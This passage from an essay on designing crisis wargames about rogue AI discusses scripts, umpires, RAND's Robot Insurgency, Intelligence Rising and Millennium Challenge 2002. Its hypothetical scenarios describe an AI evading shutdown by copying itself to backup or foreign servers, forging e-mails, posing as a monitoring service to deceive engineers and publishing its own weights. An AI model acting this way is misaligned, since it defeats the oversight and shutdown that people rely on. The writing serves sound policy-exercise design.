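The saving makes the AI less adaptive. After two turns with four options each, there are 16 possible histories but only three texts, so each text has to cover an average of more than five histories. After three turns, the average is more than 21.

Suppose in turn 2 of the data-centre game the committee can e-mail the company an order to shut down the main site, send officials to cut the power unannounced, disconnect the site from the internet but leave it running, or just watch. An author might sort these choices by their effect on the main site, which is shut down, disconnected or left alone. Both ways of shutting it down then lead to the same text for turn 3, in which a copy of the AI starts work at the backup site.

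But the AI reads the company's e-mail, so it had time to react only when the order was e-mailed. A live AI player would have acted differently in each case. Under the merged script, a committee that kept its plan secret faces the same turn 3 as one that announced it, and may conclude that secrecy made no difference.

Sorting the outcomes by what the AI knows would be better. To the copy at the backup site, an unannounced power cut and a disconnection look the same, since contact with the main site stops in both cases. These two orders can share a text, and the e-mailed shutdown can have its own. The script still has three texts for the turn, but the committee's secrecy now affects which one is used. The shared text still omits one difference between the two orders, since only a disconnection leaves the committee with a trapped copy it could study. Ashwell observes that stories with rejoining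 paths usually depend on a record of earlier choices, so that those choices still count later. In a crisis game, the umpires can keep such a record and use it to fill in a sentence left open in the text, for example about whether engineers have a running copy to examine.

### Testing the script on newcomers

Under the Homeland Security guidance, the facilitator walks the staff through the timeline and how each inject will arrive before an exercise. This walkthrough will catch a phone call meant for a role that nobody is playing. It can't show whether people new to the scenario would reach the planned decision, because the staff already know what is coming.

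To test the script, the author needs three or four people who haven't seen it. The author reads them the opening, asks what they would order before showing them any options, and writes down the answers. An order that fits no branch suggests that either a branch is missing or the briefing left something unexplained. In the data-centre game, if two of the four testers want to phone the hospital first, the author should write the hospital's reply. The author should also ask the testers what they think is causing the events, to see whether they have already guessed the twist.

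The AI's part needs a test too, since testers who play the committee will mainly examine the committee's choices. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests asking whether an AI scenario's world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that serve it best, given what the others are doing. A tester might ask why an AI that can read the company's e-mail has never forged any. The author then has to write a forgery into the script or add a reason for its absence to the ground truth, such as a signature the AI can't copy.

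### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND's Robot Insurgency used a much simpler script. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two turns, each with only one version, so players received the same news in the second turn whatever they had recommended in the first. The exercise is part of a series about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some researchers define as AI that could do every intellectual task at least as well as a human. Each session takes two hours and involves ten to sixteen participants, who do not need to prepare.

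RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, advising the US president on how to respond, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor who had called the meeting. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between groups, with one official in the third and only officials in the fourth.

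In turn 1, the committee learns of a huge cyberattack on software-controlled machines, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss who did it, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

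Turn 2 takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own. These agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their motives. The committee discusses what to do next and reviews its earlier advice.

The main finding is that the response participants wanted depended on attribution, meaning who had carried out the attack. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the AI spread. A government can hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so acting on a wrong guess could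 rule out the right response.

Participants therefore wanted the government to be able to analyse an AI system and trace its origin quickly. Many noted that the people who could do this mostly work for private companies. Participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

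In all four runs, participants doubted that the United States could shut down its software-controlled machines on a large scale. They wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems, but they didn't know which those were. When they tried to list the infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors, which wasn't detailed enough. A targeted shutdown would also need the cooperation of the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Some participants suggested building physical off-switches into the machines, since an attacker might have compromised any software switch. In two runs, participants discussed what such switches would mean for security and civil rights.

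The AI never communicated with the committee. Participants had to guess its goals before they could recommend anything, and they said they needed to better understand what might motivate a rogue AI and how it might think. They also wanted ways to counterattack, and their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

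The script made several things impossible to test, though this is an inference from the design and not a finding that RAND reports. One such thing is whether the AI would have interfered with the search for a culprit. By the participants' own reasoning, the AI had a strong motive to plant evidence against China, because the United States could not prepare for war with China and also work with it to contain the AI. A live AI player might well have tried this. In the scripted version, the correct answer arrived a week later, so the exercise shows how much the participants wanted to know who was responsible, but not whether they would have found out.

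The shutdown plans met no resistance either, because the exercise ended with turn 2, before the agents could respond to any plan for dealing with them. An AI that saw data centres being shut down one after another would presumably move, hide, or retaliate against whichever system came next. The order in which the government acted would then matter a great deal.

It is also unclear what the AI's silence meant. The players could argue about what it wanted, but they couldn't make it an offer and see how it responded. Real agents might stay silent because talking would reveal them, or because they had nothing to say to a government. In the game, the AI may have been silent only because nobody was playing it. With a live AI player, silence would have been a choice that gave up any chance to bargain.

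RAND wanted to learn which judgments, capabilities and plans officials would look for in a crisis, and a scripted AI that does the same thing every time is still enough for that. The conflict between the possible responses emerged in turn 1, before the players knew who the attacker was, so a cleverer AI in turn 2 would not have changed it.

### Testing a plan against conditions

This use of a script has a precedent in military gaming. CNA (2020), a US research organisation that designs wargames, argues that a wargame, unlike a war, doesn't always need an opposing side. Planners may instead want to test a plan against a difficult environment. They might check whether a new ship suits the waters where it will serve, or whether plans for foreign militaries to cooperate after a humanitarian disaster are realistic. Players draw up a plan, senior officers or outside experts challenge it, and the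 players revise it in the next turn. CNA also says that players often learn as much from their own discussions before each move as from the response to it.

A government's plan for an AI emergency can fail in many ways even if the AI does nothing clever. The official who can authorise a shutdown may be on a plane. The data centre may belong to a foreign company whose night staff don't recognise the ministry's number. A hospital may need six hours to move its records when the plan allows two. To find such weaknesses, the designer needs the AI to create particular conditions at a particular time, which was McHugh's reason for letting the control group run the opponent.

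Uncertainty can be one of the conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in Washington that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference followed, and then hints that China might have achieved AGI. Participants played US agencies and foreign governments. One participant, Peter Huang, said that the government had no plan or manual for any of these contingencies. His remark is about the government's preparedness, and would be just as true if the AI in the exercise had behaved stupidly.

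The argument for testing a plan against conditions written in advance is weaker when the plan is supposed to contain the AI, because a capable AI might change its behaviour when it learns what the plan can do. As with a live AI player, the committee's defeat is therefore more informative than its victory, since a successful plan has coped only with the conditions the scenario's author thought of.

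### How scripts fail

Players soon notice when their orders make no difference. If the AI reaches the power grid in turn 3 whether or not the committee cuts off the data centre, somebody asks why they bothered to vote. Players then stop asking what happened to their orders, which is the sign for umpires to watch for. Weuve and colleagues warn that players who feel they have no control behave much like bored ones. They stir up trouble or drop out of their roles, and others follow them.

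An author can check for this fault before anyone plays by covering up the committee's orders in the test notes. If the notes still read as one continuous story, the orders have no effect. Even when the AI's action has to stay fixed, an order can change the circumstances around it, such as how many records the hospital has already moved or whether the press knows.

A script can also end too early, before the players' actions have had results, a problem Weuve and colleagues list. Any two-turn script has this problem with the players' second-turn decisions. RAND partly made up for it by asking participants at the end to reassess their turn 1 recommendations.

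Another common failure is that the players guess the twist. One of them says "it's the AI" in the first five minutes, or the committee gives the kind of order that would suggest a leak in a game with a live AI player. From then on the players try to outguess the author. The Davis Center's *Race Against the AI* shows how strong a real surprise can be. In Red Horizon 2018, an exercise about negotiations between great powers, an AI took over the American team's systems and began a 50-second countdown to a nuclear first strike. The staff member at the computer cancelled the last launch with about five seconds left. One participant said nobody had arrived thinking this was possible. The essay leaves open whether the organisers had planned it.

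People who accept an invitation to a game about dangerous AI think such AI is possible. Regular players also learn an organiser's habits. Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in RAND's series. In these exercises the crisis usually gets worse in the second turn, and anyone who has attended two or three of them will expect that.

The safest remedy is to write a decision that stays hard even for players who predicted it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on another exercise in the series, which RAND ran six times. In turn 1, players learn of a $200 billion Chinese programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, an American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support. A player who predicts the company's announcement still has to decide whether to believe it and what to offer.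 Robot Insurgency depends more on keeping its secret, because players who were sure from the start that an AI was responsible would have had much less reason to discuss how to respond to China or to terrorists.

The most damaging fault is a script that assumes its conclusion. Suppose every shutdown in the data-centre script fails, and the organisers then report that shutdowns don't work against a rogue AI. Their finding only repeats what the author wrote into the script. Weuve and colleagues describe games with a preordained outcome, in which a player who tries to win breaks the game. During play, the fault shows when the umpire has to keep inventing reasons why sensible proposals can't work.

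After play, the organisers can check whether each finding came from a line in the script. In Robot Insurgency, many participants said that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI, but Smith and colleagues link this to how far the agents had already spread in the scenario, which the author chose. Participants also concluded that the right response to China would rule out the right response to an AI. They worked this out from what they knew of foreign policy, not from the scenario, so the finding deserves more weight.

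It also helps to show the script beforehand to somebody who disagrees with the author about how dangerous AI is. The AI Futures Project recommends "what if?" questions to expose hidden optimism, such as what would happen if a company's chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator. A sceptic can use the same method to expose hidden pessimism, by asking what would happen if the technician pulled the plug at once, or if the copy arrived damaged and wouldn't run. If the author's only answer is that the AI has to survive for the story to work, the organisers shouldn't report its survival as a finding.

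## Letting the umpire decide the AI's behaviour during play

An umpire who decides the AI's actions during play doesn't need to predict what the committee will do. If the committee in the data-centre game leaves the servers alone and arrests the company's chief executive, the umpire reads the order and works out how the AI would respond. The drawback is that sceptics can't inspect the AI's behaviour in advance, as they could with a script, because the umpire decides it on the day with twelve people waiting.

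### Judgement, tables and dice

The umpire can choose the AI's next action by judgement, look it up in a table of conditions and responses, or roll dice with stated odds.

An umpire using judgement considers the AI's goals, what it has learned and what it can do. In the data-centre game, the AI learns of the arrest from the company lawyers' e-mails. If the chief executive had been resisting a shutdown and his deputy is more timid, the umpire might decide that the AI writes to the deputy in a board member's name, urging her to keep the servers on until the lawyers have finished. Few script authors would have prepared that letter, although it follows directly from the committee's order. Another umpire might have equally good reasons to make the AI hide instead.

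A table of conditions lists things the AI might learn and how it responds to each. If it learns that a shutdown is coming, it starts copying itself. If it loses contact with another copy, it stays silent for a turn. If somebody who protected it loses power, it approaches the successor. Otherwise it gathers information. The umpire reads down the list and uses the first line that applies, even if two conditions hold at once. The lines depend on the AI's situation, not on the sequence of the committee's choices as a script's branches do, so the same four work in any turn. The table also makes the AI predictable. A committee that has worked out the first line can send a false e-mail about a shutdown and watch for the traffic the copying creates, which is fair only if a real AI would also be fooled.

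When using dice, the umpire lists several possible actions and the odds of each. The table below shows an example for a copy of the AI at the backup site, after the committee has acted against the main one. The umpire rolls a ten-sided die.

| The AI's next action | If it read about the shutdown in an e-mail | If it lost contact with the main site without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to copy itself to a server abroad | 1–5 (50%) | 1–2 (20%) |
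| Stays silent at the backup site | 6–7 (20%) | 3–8 (60%) |
| Offers the company's engineers its help | 8–9 (20%) | 9 (10%) |
| Asks the committee to negotiate | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |

Suppose officials arrive unannounced and cut the power. The copy at the backup site notices only that contact has stopped, so the umpire uses the right-hand column and rolls a 9. The AI writes to the engineers, posing as a monitoring service, and offers to help restore the main site. The roll decides what the AI tries, but not whether it works. The umpire gives the engineers a one-in-three chance of believing the message and rolls a six-sided die, needing a 1 or a 2. It comes up 4, so the engineers forward the message to the committee, which now knows that something is still running. Six times in ten, the players would have heard nothing, and the umpire can show them the column in the debrief so that they don't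 conclude that cutting the power usually makes the AI reveal itself.

Rolling again every turn makes the AI erratic. If the right-hand column applies for three turns in a row, the AI stays silent throughout only about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), even though silence is the most likely choice each turn. To allow for a patient AI, the umpire can roll once for a strategy, such as hiding, and keep to it until the AI learns something new. The AI Futures Project's exercise similarly sets the AI's goals with a roll at the start.

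The odds can also change as the AI grows more capable. In one hobbyist game about rival AI projects, each project's AI has a power rating in scientific notation, so a rating of 744,000 is 7.44 × 10⁵ and has an exponent of 5. Every turn the player rolls a six-sided die and adds one. If the total is less than the exponent, the AI has launched itself and manipulates what the player does from then on. The chance of a launch is one in six at an exponent of 3, one in two at 5, and 100% at 8. Players keep rolling after their AI has secretly launched, so that a missing roll doesn't reveal the launch.

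Stating the odds still requires the umpire's judgement, but moves it to a time when there is leisure to argue about it. The odds can also go out of date. In his essay in the study by Weuve and colleagues, Rubel recalls a large student wargame in which the air commanders kept complaining about their results. The staff investigated and found that their computer program gave tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. Somebody had entered the figure before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles came into use, and it had remained through every update since. Odds about what an AI can do will go out of date faster, so whoever writes them should record the date and the reason for each.

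### The design of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. It grew out of a three-person exercise in Oxford in 2017, and the researchers who developed it have moved more and more of the umpire's decisions into rules.

In the earliest version, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, wrote after more than 30 events that the results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", meaning the umpire's picture of how technology and politics work. They tried to keep that picture sound by following the research literature. One game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and newspaper reports that somebody had developed AGI. The newspaper's sources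 were between 25% and 75% confident that the system was safe. The players had not chosen how the AI would behave, since the umpire determined the technology's progress and reported the doubts about its safety as news.

Avin and colleagues also gave players a rule of thumb for staying realistic without being dull. About one action in ten should be something the player thinks the character has only a 10% chance of doing. An umpire improvising an AI could use the same rule, because an AI that makes the most plausible move every turn is predictable.

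The next version had eight players, two each for the American and Chinese governments and the technology companies Alphabet and Tencent. It added a technology tree, a chart on which each discovery unlocks later ones. Teams assigned their researchers to projects and rolled one die for each unit of "talent" to see whether the research succeeded. *Intelligence Rising*, an account by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, where much of the work took place, reports that such rules made sessions more consistent and let less expert people run them.

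*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the later version, drawing on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams still play states and two play companies, and none plays the AI. Each turn, a team invents and takes two "policy actions" and assigns its researchers. All the teams commit before learning what the others have done, and the umpire then resolves everything together. The technology tree now has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex settings.

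As the companies release products, predefined "concerns" arise, which are harmful consequences of AI that players can try to reduce. Concerns they ignore lower a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10 and may fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Everybody loses if the score reaches zero, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce the game to players.

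The game combines the umpire's three methods. The designers wrote the concerns beforehand, much like entries in a table, and the umpire uses dice for the research and judgement for whatever the players invent. The methods also overlap, because an umpire who chooses how many dice to roll for an action is using judgement to set its chance of success. The slides tell players that the umpire rolls several six-sided dice for an action and that a 5 or 6 is a success. If one success is enough, a single die gives a 33% chance and three dice give 70%.

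When a team tries to nationalise a company, the umpire's beliefs about the world affect what it has to roll. For the American team, the umpire may add a check for opposition in Congress, or set the government's influence against the company's to represent a court fight. China's team has an easier time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that full nationalisation is less common in the American games. That may well be realistic, but it is partly a result of the umpire's extra checks.

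### How an AI turns out unsafe

The AI matters most at the end of the game. The fourth and last level of the technology tree leads to either AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", in which many AI services do the work without a single agent in charge. A team that safely develops either one wins, but if anybody develops one with insufficient safety measures, everyone loses.

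In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' account, a team commits its researchers to the final system, often after a hurried attempt to complete the safety technologies it neglected earlier. In almost all games, the umpire then explicitly asks whether the team would rather delay. If the team goes ahead, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe. Several teams often reach this point on the same turn, and each then rolls separately. One unsafe result is enough to cause a bad ending, and the umpire narrates what follows.

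The article doesn't give the odds for the safety roll, and the facilitators differed in how they decided how safe an advanced system was. The players' earlier conduct affects the odds. A war, for example, generally lowers the chance of a safe result because it destroys data centres and safety research, kills researchers and gives everyone a reason to hurry. In one session, the Chinese government spent years checking its system before full deployment. The umpire rolled a ten-sided die, and the system was safe.

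That session is hard to reconcile with the article's claim that no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. It may not count as a delay, because China had already gained a decisive advantage in cyber power and was no longer in much of a race. Either way, the players choose whether to delay, so their choice is better evidence about how people behave under competition than anything that follows from the roll.

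Rolling separately for each system has a large effect on the story. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, two deployments will both go well only 64% of the time, and three will all go well about 51% of the time. Players will therefore learn that several simultaneous deployments are more dangerous than one, whatever they do. This is reasonable, since more attempts give more chances of failure, but the calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If the companies rely on the same safety research, their systems may all work or all fail, and a single roll for everybody would be fairer.

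In Intelligence Rising, the AI hardly ever chooses what to do. Until the final turn it is a product, a source of trouble or a weapon that others use, and then a dice roll decides whether it is dangerous. The umpire has to supply its motives and methods in a closing narration, when the players can no longer respond. The data-centre game begins roughly where Intelligence Rising stops. Its designer can borrow the older game's treatment of how a race produces an unsafe system, but will find little there about what such a system does when a government acts against it.

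### The AI's mind and its judge

If the AI acts throughout the game and the umpire improvises its behaviour, the umpire decides both what the AI tries and whether it succeeds. When a live AI player proposes a weak plan, someone else judges it and can tell the player that it is weak. But an umpire who has just thought of a plan for the AI already finds it plausible, which may bias the odds they set for it.

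Military gamers have disagreed about how neutral umpires can be. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that the usual methods of ruling become unreliable on new problems with little experience or data behind them, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict. He says this happens mainly because designers mistake umpires, who are dominant players, for impartial controllers, and because they treat the players' decisions as the game's main output. If he is right, anyone analysing a crisis game has to study the umpire's decisions as closely as the committee's.

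His argument fits a dangerous AI well, because players have no experience of one with which to challenge the umpire's ruling.

Downes-Martin exempts games that teach officers about situations experts already understand well. Intelligence Rising is primarily a teaching game, but it does not qualify for this exemption. Nobody understands the arrival of AGI that well, so its umpires are teaching their best guess about what would happen.

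An umpire with a lesson in mind can favour it without intending to cheat. CSER says one purpose of Intelligence Rising is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to people who work on policy. The designers set technical progress faster than they themselves expected, so that players would consider the possibility. They later found, to their chagrin, that the faster pace was surprisingly accurate. They also designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause trouble unless governments act early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies outpaced governments in most games. We can learn something about those players from their failure to act early, but not from the companies' speed, because the designers chose it.

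The umpire also feels pressure to provide a good ending. A session of Intelligence Rising lasts about four hours, and after that long the participants want to see how it turns out. In the data-centre game, an AI that hides successfully at the backup site leaves the umpire with nothing to announce at the end. The umpire may then be tempted to have it seize the power grid, even though staying hidden would be safer for it.

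Even a remark from the umpire can change how a game ends. In a session of Intelligence Rising in which Alphabet openly began developing AGI, the player in charge of China had considered only anonymous cyberattacks. The umpire told him in a private call that other countries would condone military force. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons. The remark may have been a fair answer about how the world would react, but the umpire who made it would also rule on the attack.

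Sympathy for a struggling team can push the umpire in the other direction. If the committee has lost three times running and the players are losing interest, the umpire can have the AI make a careless mistake. The players recover and enjoy the last hour, but they leave believing that AIs of this kind make careless mistakes. In Intelligence Rising, umpires can introduce a research breakthrough as an outside discovery, which lets several companies pursue the final system at once. This is reasonable, because outside discoveries do happen and the game has no team for small start-ups. But a breakthrough introduced just as one company is about to win also keeps the other three teams in the game, and an observer couldn't tell which reason the umpire had.

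Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge much of this. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, supplied the recollections and wrote the article, and they say they pushed stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. In their limitations section, they add that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that comparing lessons with other teams who develop such games would be illuminating.

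Having the umpire also control the AI still has advantages. The game moves faster, the AI's actions are consistent with the rulings, and the umpire can steer the committee back if it strays from the decision the game is about. In a first session with newcomers, these advantages may matter more than impartiality. The arrangement becomes a problem when the organisers want to report what the AI managed to do.

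### Reducing the conflict

An umpire can write down the AI's aim before play, on the same page as its powers and what it can observe, and seal the page in an envelope until the debrief. This makes it harder to turn a cautious AI into a reckless one when the game drags. But the aim doesn't determine each action, because an AI whose aim is to keep running might hide, flee or bargain. The umpire can also write down the AI's action each turn before reading the committee's orders, just as the teams in Intelligence Rising commit to their actions without seeing each other's. The AI then can't dodge a raid it had no way of expecting. If the AI would have learned of an order in time to react, the umpire reads that order first and notes how the AI found out.

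Splitting the work between two umpires removes the conflict more directly. One chooses the AI's actions and sees only what the AI could see, while the other reads all the orders and rules on the results. The first umpire still isn't a live AI player, because they work for the control staff. The arrangement fails if the two confer between turns, and it does little to correct beliefs they share. If both think an AI can talk anyone into anything, the first will have it phone people and the second will rule that the calls succeed. Pairing an umpire who is worried about AI with one who is sceptical helps, but a small game may not have a second umpire. A lone umpire can at least do the two jobs at different times, writing down the AI's action before considering its odds of success.

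If the umpire announces the odds before a roll, players can object to them before the dice are thrown. For example, if the umpire gives a one-in-three chance that the engineers believe the AI's message, a committee member who has run a night shift can say it is too high or too low. Announcing the odds also makes defeat easier to accept. Weuve and colleagues quote advice that players who know the likely range of results will attribute an unlucky one to the fortunes of war, not "a dastardly plot of the control team". The umpire can't announce everything, since giving the odds that the AI flees abroad would reveal to the committee that fleeing is an option. A workable rule is to announce the odds of results that the characters could estimate, and keep the odds of the AI's choices for the debrief.

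Players also need to know why a plan failed, to the extent that their characters would. Rubel describes umpires who report losses without explaining them, leaving commanders to guess why their forces did badly. He doesn't accept this as a simulation of the fog of war, because it comes from umpires being hurried, not from events in the game. If the shutdown fails because a technician was slow, the company's site manager would say so, and the umpire should tell the players. Otherwise the committee may wrongly attribute the failure to a clever move by the AI and spend the next turn preparing against it.

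The easiest remedy is to keep a log. Rubel calls it a "hand wave" when umpires let something happen without checking that it could, and he recommends that the game director insist that they record their major assumptions. For an AI, each entry needs only a line or two: "Turn 3. Knows contact with main site has stopped. Offers engineers help, because table roll was 9. Engineers believe it on 1 or 2, since they've had no warning of impostors. Rolled 4, not believed." Anyone who thinks engineers are more gullible than that can see how much of the result depended on the assumption.

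Avin and colleagues end each game by revealing whatever was hidden and asking players to record where they disagree with how the umpire resolved actions. They consider this crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. By contrast, *AGI development role-playing game*, a post about a game based on Intelligence Rising, makes sharing secret actions optional. Between rounds, the organisers take an extra five to ten minutes, if needed, to write new developments based on the players' actions and "additional imaginary events". Players who never learn which developments were imaginary can't tell what their own decisions caused.

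The log and the sealed aim take almost no effort, so designers have little excuse for leaving them out. A designer who can do one more thing should find a second umpire before working on the odds, because precise odds are no protection when the same person invents both the plan and the numbers. None of these remedies helps an umpire think of what a much smarter AI would do, and a live AI player has the same limit.

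### Signs of a badly run AI

The most common fault is inconsistent powers. For example, the AI reads the company's e-mail in turn 2. In turn 4 the company e-mails its staff the time of a raid on the backup site, and the AI does nothing because the umpire has forgotten that it can read the message. An AI can also become more capable without explanation, as when it needs eleven hours to copy itself on Monday but only minutes on Wednesday. Players notice, and ask why it didn't do that before. If the umpire has to answer with a new fact about the AI, such as an upgrade nobody had mentioned, its powers probably were inconsistent. Keeping a list of the AI's powers, with the turn in which it gained each one, prevents most of these lapses. New powers then need a cause in the story, which the committee has a chance to discover.

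When the umpire rescues the players, it is harder to notice during play because the people who benefit don't complain. One sign in the log is that the AI's mistakes cluster just after the committee's worst turns. Another is that the umpire stops using dice when a roll could end the game, or rolls first and then decides what counts as success. The umpire can test a doubtful ruling by asking whether it would have been the same if the committee had been winning. If a game needs to keep a beaten committee playing, it is more honest to announce the change, for example by giving the players a second chance at the same turn, than to have the AI blunder.

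Some umpires have the AI act only when the story needs it to. It does nothing for two turns while the ministers quarrel, then strikes as soon as the conversation flags. Written notes help distinguish this from patience, as they do with a live AI player, because the umpire will have written nothing before the AI strikes. Requiring an entry every turn, even "waits, because the inspectors leave on Friday", makes the umpire consider the AI's position when nothing dramatic is due. It also gives the committee evidence to find, such as an invoice for servers the AI rented during a quiet turn.

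## Limiting a live AI player and combining the two methods

An umpire who improvises the AI's actions can always have it wait for a better moment, but a live AI player may not want to wait. Suppose that in turn 1 of the data-centre game, before the committee has ordered anything, the AI player posts a complete copy of the model on a public file-sharing site, and strangers download it within the hour. The organisers had built the session around whether the committee would cut the power to a site that a hospital depends on, but that decision no longer matters because no shutdown can recall the copies.

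The umpires could let the AI's upload stand. The committee would then spend the afternoon on a problem nobody had prepared, and the organisers would learn that their planned decision may come too late. The umpires could instead weaken the move by ruling that the site deleted the file before anyone had finished downloading it. They could also reset the game to the start of turn 1 and rule out the upload, while keeping a record of the first attempt. Or they could forbid the move before the committee hears of it and ask for another order. Forbidding it takes the least time and leaves the least record, so the committee may leave believing that the AI couldn't have published itself.

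In 2002, the organisers of a US military exercise weakened, reset and forbade an opponent's moves within three weeks. Wargame designers still use the exercise as a warning.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002, in which Paul Van Riper's side sank 19 American ships, involved 13,500 people and cost $250 million. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly through better information and coordination. Commanders directed simulated forces while real paratroopers and marines carried out landings in the United States. In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) drew on the official report and interviews with most of the senior officials involved. He counts 350 people on Blue, the American side, and 90 on Red, the opponent.

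Van Riper had reason to be wary. In an exercise the year before, control staff told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, even though Blue's commander never knew where they were. The staff had assumed that future sensors would find them. According to Zenko, the command promised Van Riper that the next exercise would be honest free play. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, declared just before that exercise began that Red had the ability to win.

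Blue opened with an ultimatum of eight demands, the last of which was surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first. His forces fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives made suicide attacks. The barrage overwhelmed the fleet's defences in what he remembered as five or ten minutes.

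Three accounts agree that Blue fought on with ships it had lost, but they differ on how the fleet came back. Zenko writes that Kernan told the control staff to refloat the ships because real troops were waiting to carry out their landings. Van Riper (2002) writes in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* that control instead changed its ruling to declare only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship, and that it chose the losses so that Blue could continue. Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge, who worked on red teams for the exercise, write in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* that control restored the fleet several times and took away some of Red's capabilities each time.

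The Pentagon first released part of Van Riper's secret report in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it. The report lists each limit on Red, usually with control's reason for it and Van Riper's opinion of how much it damaged the findings. The table gives five of these limits.

| Limit on Red | Control's reason | Damage to the findings, according to Van Riper |
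|---|---|---|
| No significant attacks at night, except in response to Blue | Too few staff to run the game around the clock | Significant |
| No mines or missile attacks while Blue's ships moved into the Gulf before the start | Blue couldn't revise its orders in that period | Moderate |
| No shooting down of an airliner in US military service | The deployment schedule ran on a computer that staff couldn't interrupt | Moderate to significant |
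| No chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's commander; later, secrecy rules | Significant |
| Control directs Red's forces from 29 July | Blue hadn't created the conditions for its landings | Very significant |

From 29 July, control bypassed Van Riper and sent its instructions to Red's chief of staff. In one message, it ordered air-defence units to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes. If that didn't clear a path for the landings, control would turn off whatever had survived. Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser. On 5 August, Blue found it was too weak to take four disputed islands, so control had Red script a surrender on two of them. The official report, which Zenko quotes, acknowledges that Red's free play "was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

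### What the organisers said in defence

Kernan answered the criticism at a Pentagon briefing that September, alongside Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments. The transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), records Kernan's argument that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. Kernan said the organisers had to test particular concepts and had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated a landing zone in a real war, Blue would have waited or landed elsewhere, but the organisers had neither the time nor the training areas for that. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted an unnamed officer who was blunter: "You can't stop the entire game when one side gets too clever."

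Kernan also questioned the strike itself. The simulation placed Blue's ships where the real ones were, and the real ships had to stay in training lanes near the coast. The fleet therefore appeared within sight of Red's shore instead of over the horizon, where the navy would normally fight. Staff had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because the systems kept attacking civilian traffic. If Kernan is right, Van Riper won partly because of faults in the model.

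Van Riper's report describes a check on one such fault. The simulation didn't let Blue's missiles shoot down missiles fired from aircraft, so a retired naval officer recalculated the losses without any hits from the air. Only one more ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, would have survived. The recalculation answers only part of Kernan's objection, because removing those hits doesn't move the fleet away from the shore.

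The limits mattered for only some of the findings. Kernan reported that Blue's commander had kept in touch with more than 400 planners from an aircraft, losing contact for only about 15 minutes. A scripted enemy would have been enough to test that. But according to *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), the central hypothesis was that Blue could conduct rapid decisive operations against "a determined 2007 enemy". The exercise was no longer testing this once control was giving the enemy its orders. Myers, an analyst at the command, wrote that most participants judged the exercise a success.

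Cash said the organisers learned from the strike. Blue was trying out a new method of assessing the enemy, which the command had promoted as a way to see and know everything. Cash knew both sides' plans and could see the attack coming, but Blue's staff had no idea. The strike therefore provided some of the best evidence about the new method, though the organisers then undid its results.

### What carries over to a game with an AI player

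The designer of a tabletop game has no paratroopers waiting, and resetting the data-centre game to turn 1 takes perhaps half an hour, so most of Kernan's practical defence doesn't apply. Time is still limited, because twelve busy people have given up an afternoon to take part and will leave at five.

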